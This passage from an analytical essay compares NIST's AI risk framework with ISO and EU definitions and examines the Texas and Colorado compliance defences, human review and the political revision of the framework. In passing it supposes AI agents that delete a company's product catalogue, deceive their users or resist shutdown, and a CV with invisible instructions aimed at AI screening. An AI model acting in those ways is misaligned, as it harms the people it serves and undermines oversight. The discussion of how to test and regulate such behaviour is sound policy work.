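The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should work correctly and dependably, be safe, withstand attacks and mishaps, protect privacy and treat people fairly. The other two characteristics pair accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. NIST copied several of the definitions from ISO. The chapter on these characteristics, also online as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definition of "validation" from ISO 9000 and its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness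 and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary published in 2022.

NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". A real system can meet that standard, but not the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which requires it to maintain performance under "any circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. An agent that used its skills to hurt someone in a new situation would fail this test, even if its performance scores stayed the same.

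NIST's definition of safety covers danger to property and the environment as well as to life and health. An agent that deleted a company's product catalogue could therefore be unsafe under that definition, yet the deletion might not count as harm under the European risk management draft, which excludes most damage to property.

### What, how and why

NIST cites no ISO source for transparency, explainability and interpretability. It links each term to a question, and the following table applies these questions to the applicant whose bank refused her a loan because its model penalised transfers abroad.

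| NIST's term | Question | Answer in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The model gave her 45 points, and the bank requires 50 |
| Explainability | How did the system decide? | It added points for income and deducted points for debt and for transfers abroad |
| Interpretability | Why, and what does the result mean to the user? | A score below 50 means that the bank considers the risk of default too high |

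Interpretability researchers mostly work on the "how" question, so NIST would call their subject explainability. Someone who submitted a circuit trace as evidence of interpretability would, in NIST's terms, be submitting evidence of explainability. The mistake would probably matter little, because one outcome in the framework covers both explaining the model and interpreting its output. The international specification TS 6254 adds to the confusion by using "explainability" as the umbrella term.

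A greater weakness is that very little explanation may be enough. NIST suggests managing the risk from poor explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the audience. The bank could describe its system in general terms without discovering the penalty for transfers.

### The joint EU-US list

In 2023, EU and U.S. experts working for the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for cooperation between the two, tried to agree on a shared AI vocabulary. They produced the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which contains 65 terms.

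The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation. They set aside as "pending" any term whose meaning was fixed for the time being by a legislative or other official process. This kept them from interfering with lawmakers but also excluded many of the definitions most likely to have legal consequences. They made at least one exception, the entry for "input data", which draws on the proposed AI Act.

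For the remaining terms, they compared the European and American definitions where both existed, then chose one or combined them. For "model validation", they used ISO/IEC's wording. For "adversarial machine learning", the European definition described an input designed to fool a model, while the American one described the study of attacks and defences. The final entry contains parts of both.

The combined entry describes the hostile input as one that looks valid to a human. This description fits the CV with invisible instructions better than the European cybersecurity draft's "small perturbation" does, because a recruiter would see an ordinary CV. But the joint list has no legal force, so a provider couldn't use it to override the draft's definition.

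### The defences in Texas and Colorado

The Texas law, which appears in the state code as *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty for a violation that a company cannot fix is $80,000 to $200,000.

A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing such as red teaming, or following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Profile applies NIST's general framework to generative AI, so a company whose product only calculates credit scores would probably cite the general framework instead.

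The Colorado General Assembly's earlier *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It offered a defence to companies that found and cured their own violations and were "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an alternative that the Act accepted.

| | Colorado's 2024 Act | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to find the violation | Feedback the company encouraged, red teaming or other adversarial testing, internal review | Feedback, testing, state agency guidelines, internal review |
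| When the company must follow a framework | Always | Only if it relies on internal review |
| Framework | NIST's general framework plus ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted alternative | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework |
| Must the company cure the violation? | Yes | The defence doesn't mention a cure |
| Status in December 2026 | Replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |

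Colorado's defence probably never protected anyone. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and the attorney general then promised not to enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law does not mention NIST and has no defence for following a framework.

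The Texas defence could disappear too. In its signing message, the Texas Office of the Governor noted that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress dropped the ban, but Lowenstein Sandler reports that an executive order has since challenged such laws.

### What a company would have to show

Unlike a harmonised standard, NIST's framework has no clauses marked "shall". NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations can choose among its categories.

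A company that can document 50 of the 72 outcomes could argue that it complied fully, because NIST lets users choose among them. The attorney general could reply that legislators can't have intended to protect a company that chose only the easy ones. Neither statute sets a minimum number, so a court would have to decide.

In Colorado, the company had to prove its defence, and the stronger evidence would probably have come from ISO/IEC 42001, which does contain requirements.

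The Texas defence mainly helps companies that cannot or do not fix a violation. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue a company that fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. A company that needs the defence has usually failed to do this. Read literally, the defence protects a company that found a violation and left it in place, although a court might be reluctant to accept that reading.

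Most alignment failures would never reach this stage in Texas, because the main prohibitions depend on intent. A developer violates the rule on discrimination only by intending to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. The bank's developer didn't know that its model penalised transfers abroad, so it would need no defence, however poorly it had followed NIST's framework. So the law gives companies little reason to look for goals or biases that a model has learned by accident.

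### Whether NIST's terms exclude alignment techniques

NIST's framework is more open to new methods than the European draft on risk management. NIST anticipates that organisations may need new kinds of measurement, and one of the framework's outcomes concerns tracking risks that existing techniques cannot easily assess. NIST also warns that a risk isn't low just because it can't be measured.

A European assessor could discount the interpretability test on the hiring software as experimental. Under either American defence, the company could have used the same test in an internal review without anyone having to decide whether it was state of the art. Colorado required the company to cure the violation, but did not require the test to be accepted practice.

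Colorado's 2024 Act let NIST define one technique by accepting red teaming "as those terms are defined or used" by the agency. If NIST had limited red teaming to attacks by outsiders, a test of whether an agent deceives its users might not have counted. A company could still have called the test an internal review, so the narrow definition would have done little harm.

Corrigibility fits the framework less well. NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its intended behaviour, but neither its framework nor the ISO/IEC specification on controllability addresses whether the system would resist.

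The framework doesn't require any of these techniques either. It sets no acceptable level of risk, so a company that has never tested its agent for deception can accept a high level of risk and claim to have followed the framework. Alignment researchers have more reason to worry that companies can get the same protection without doing good work than that NIST's definitions will exclude such work.

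### Colorado's definition of human review

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines its own terms. A person can request "meaningful human review" of an unfavourable decision that AI has materially influenced. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output".

This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which only requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. A reviewer who knows about the bias but approves every recommendation without looking at the evidence would not meet Colorado's definition. But the right to review applies only after the decision, and only as far as review is "commercially reasonable". If the benefits office wrongly refused 100 people a day and five asked for a review, the other 95 refusals would stand.

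The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors "used to generate the output". These words point to the actual causes of a decision, so if the penalty for transfers abroad was a principal factor, a plausible justification that left it out should not be enough. The developer may keep its model weights secret. The law doesn't cover cases where the developer itself doesn't know the factors.

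### Rewriting the framework

On 23 July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. On 11 August 2026, the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that the revision was in progress.

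The instruction does not mention robustness, transparency or human oversight, but careless editing could affect oversight. The framework's category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility contains two outcomes, one about diverse teams and one about organisations defining people's roles and responsibilities in overseeing AI systems. If NIST deleted the whole category, the oversight outcome would go too, although NIST could easily move it elsewhere.

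Because the Texas statute refers to "the most recent version", a revision of the Profile would change what companies must show, without any vote in the Texas legislature. This avoids the problem with the old password rules, which survived in other rulebooks after NIST had changed its advice. But it also lets a federal agency, acting on White House instructions, change the conditions of a defence under state law. The Action Plan refers only to the main framework, but NIST numbers the framework and its companion documents as one generation, so a major revision would probably extend to the Profile.

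### Zero drafts

NIST is also trying to speed up the writing of formal standards. In its "zero drafts" pilot, the agency prepares a preliminary text with public comments and then works with others to submit it to a standards body. By March 2026, NIST had published outlines on testing and evaluating AI and on documenting datasets and models, with full drafts as the next step.

Like NIST's zero drafts, the European drafting group of "already-active experts" is meant to produce a first text faster, but it shows its work to outsiders later than NIST does. An alignment researcher could comment on NIST's outline without joining a committee. The testing draft may be the more important of the two, because a test often determines what a general word such as "robustness" means in practice. But a zero draft shortens only the early work, because the standards body must still reach consensus on it.

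NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) lists terminology as urgent and ready for standardization, but places techniques for interpretability and explainability among subjects that need significant foundational work. It warns that a standard written before the science is ready may be counterproductive or even incoherent. This is a good reason to delay standards for circuit tracing. It also suggests caution about defining "interpretability", because a committee could fix the word's meaning before researchers know what their methods can establish.

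### Ease of change and political control

NIST plans a formal review of its framework by 2028, but it can revise the framework whenever it considers an update appropriate. It doesn't need a vote by national standards bodies or a citation in the Official Journal. This simple procedure doesn't guarantee a quick result. By August, the current revision had already taken longer than the 349 days between the start of the enquiry on EN 18286 and its citation, although the European figure leaves out the time spent writing the first draft.

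The simple procedure makes it easier for a new government to change direction. NIST wrote its 2024 standards plan under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Political bodies influence European definitions too. The Commission prescribed the meaning of "state of the art", for example, but it did so in a formal request, and a committee and the national bodies still had to agree on the standard.

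The Texas statute has no transition period like those the Commission often allows, so a company relying on the Profile might have to meet new conditions as soon as NIST published them. This speed would benefit safety if NIST added a test of whether agents accept shutdown halfway through a task, but companies could stop their oversight work just as quickly if NIST deleted the outcome on oversight.

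A state could reduce this risk by citing a dated version and having its own officials approve later ones. Its law would then change more slowly, so an outdated definition could last longer. Colorado's 2024 Act took a middle course by letting the attorney general designate other frameworks. The attorney general could have added a better option, but a company could still have relied on a weakened NIST text.
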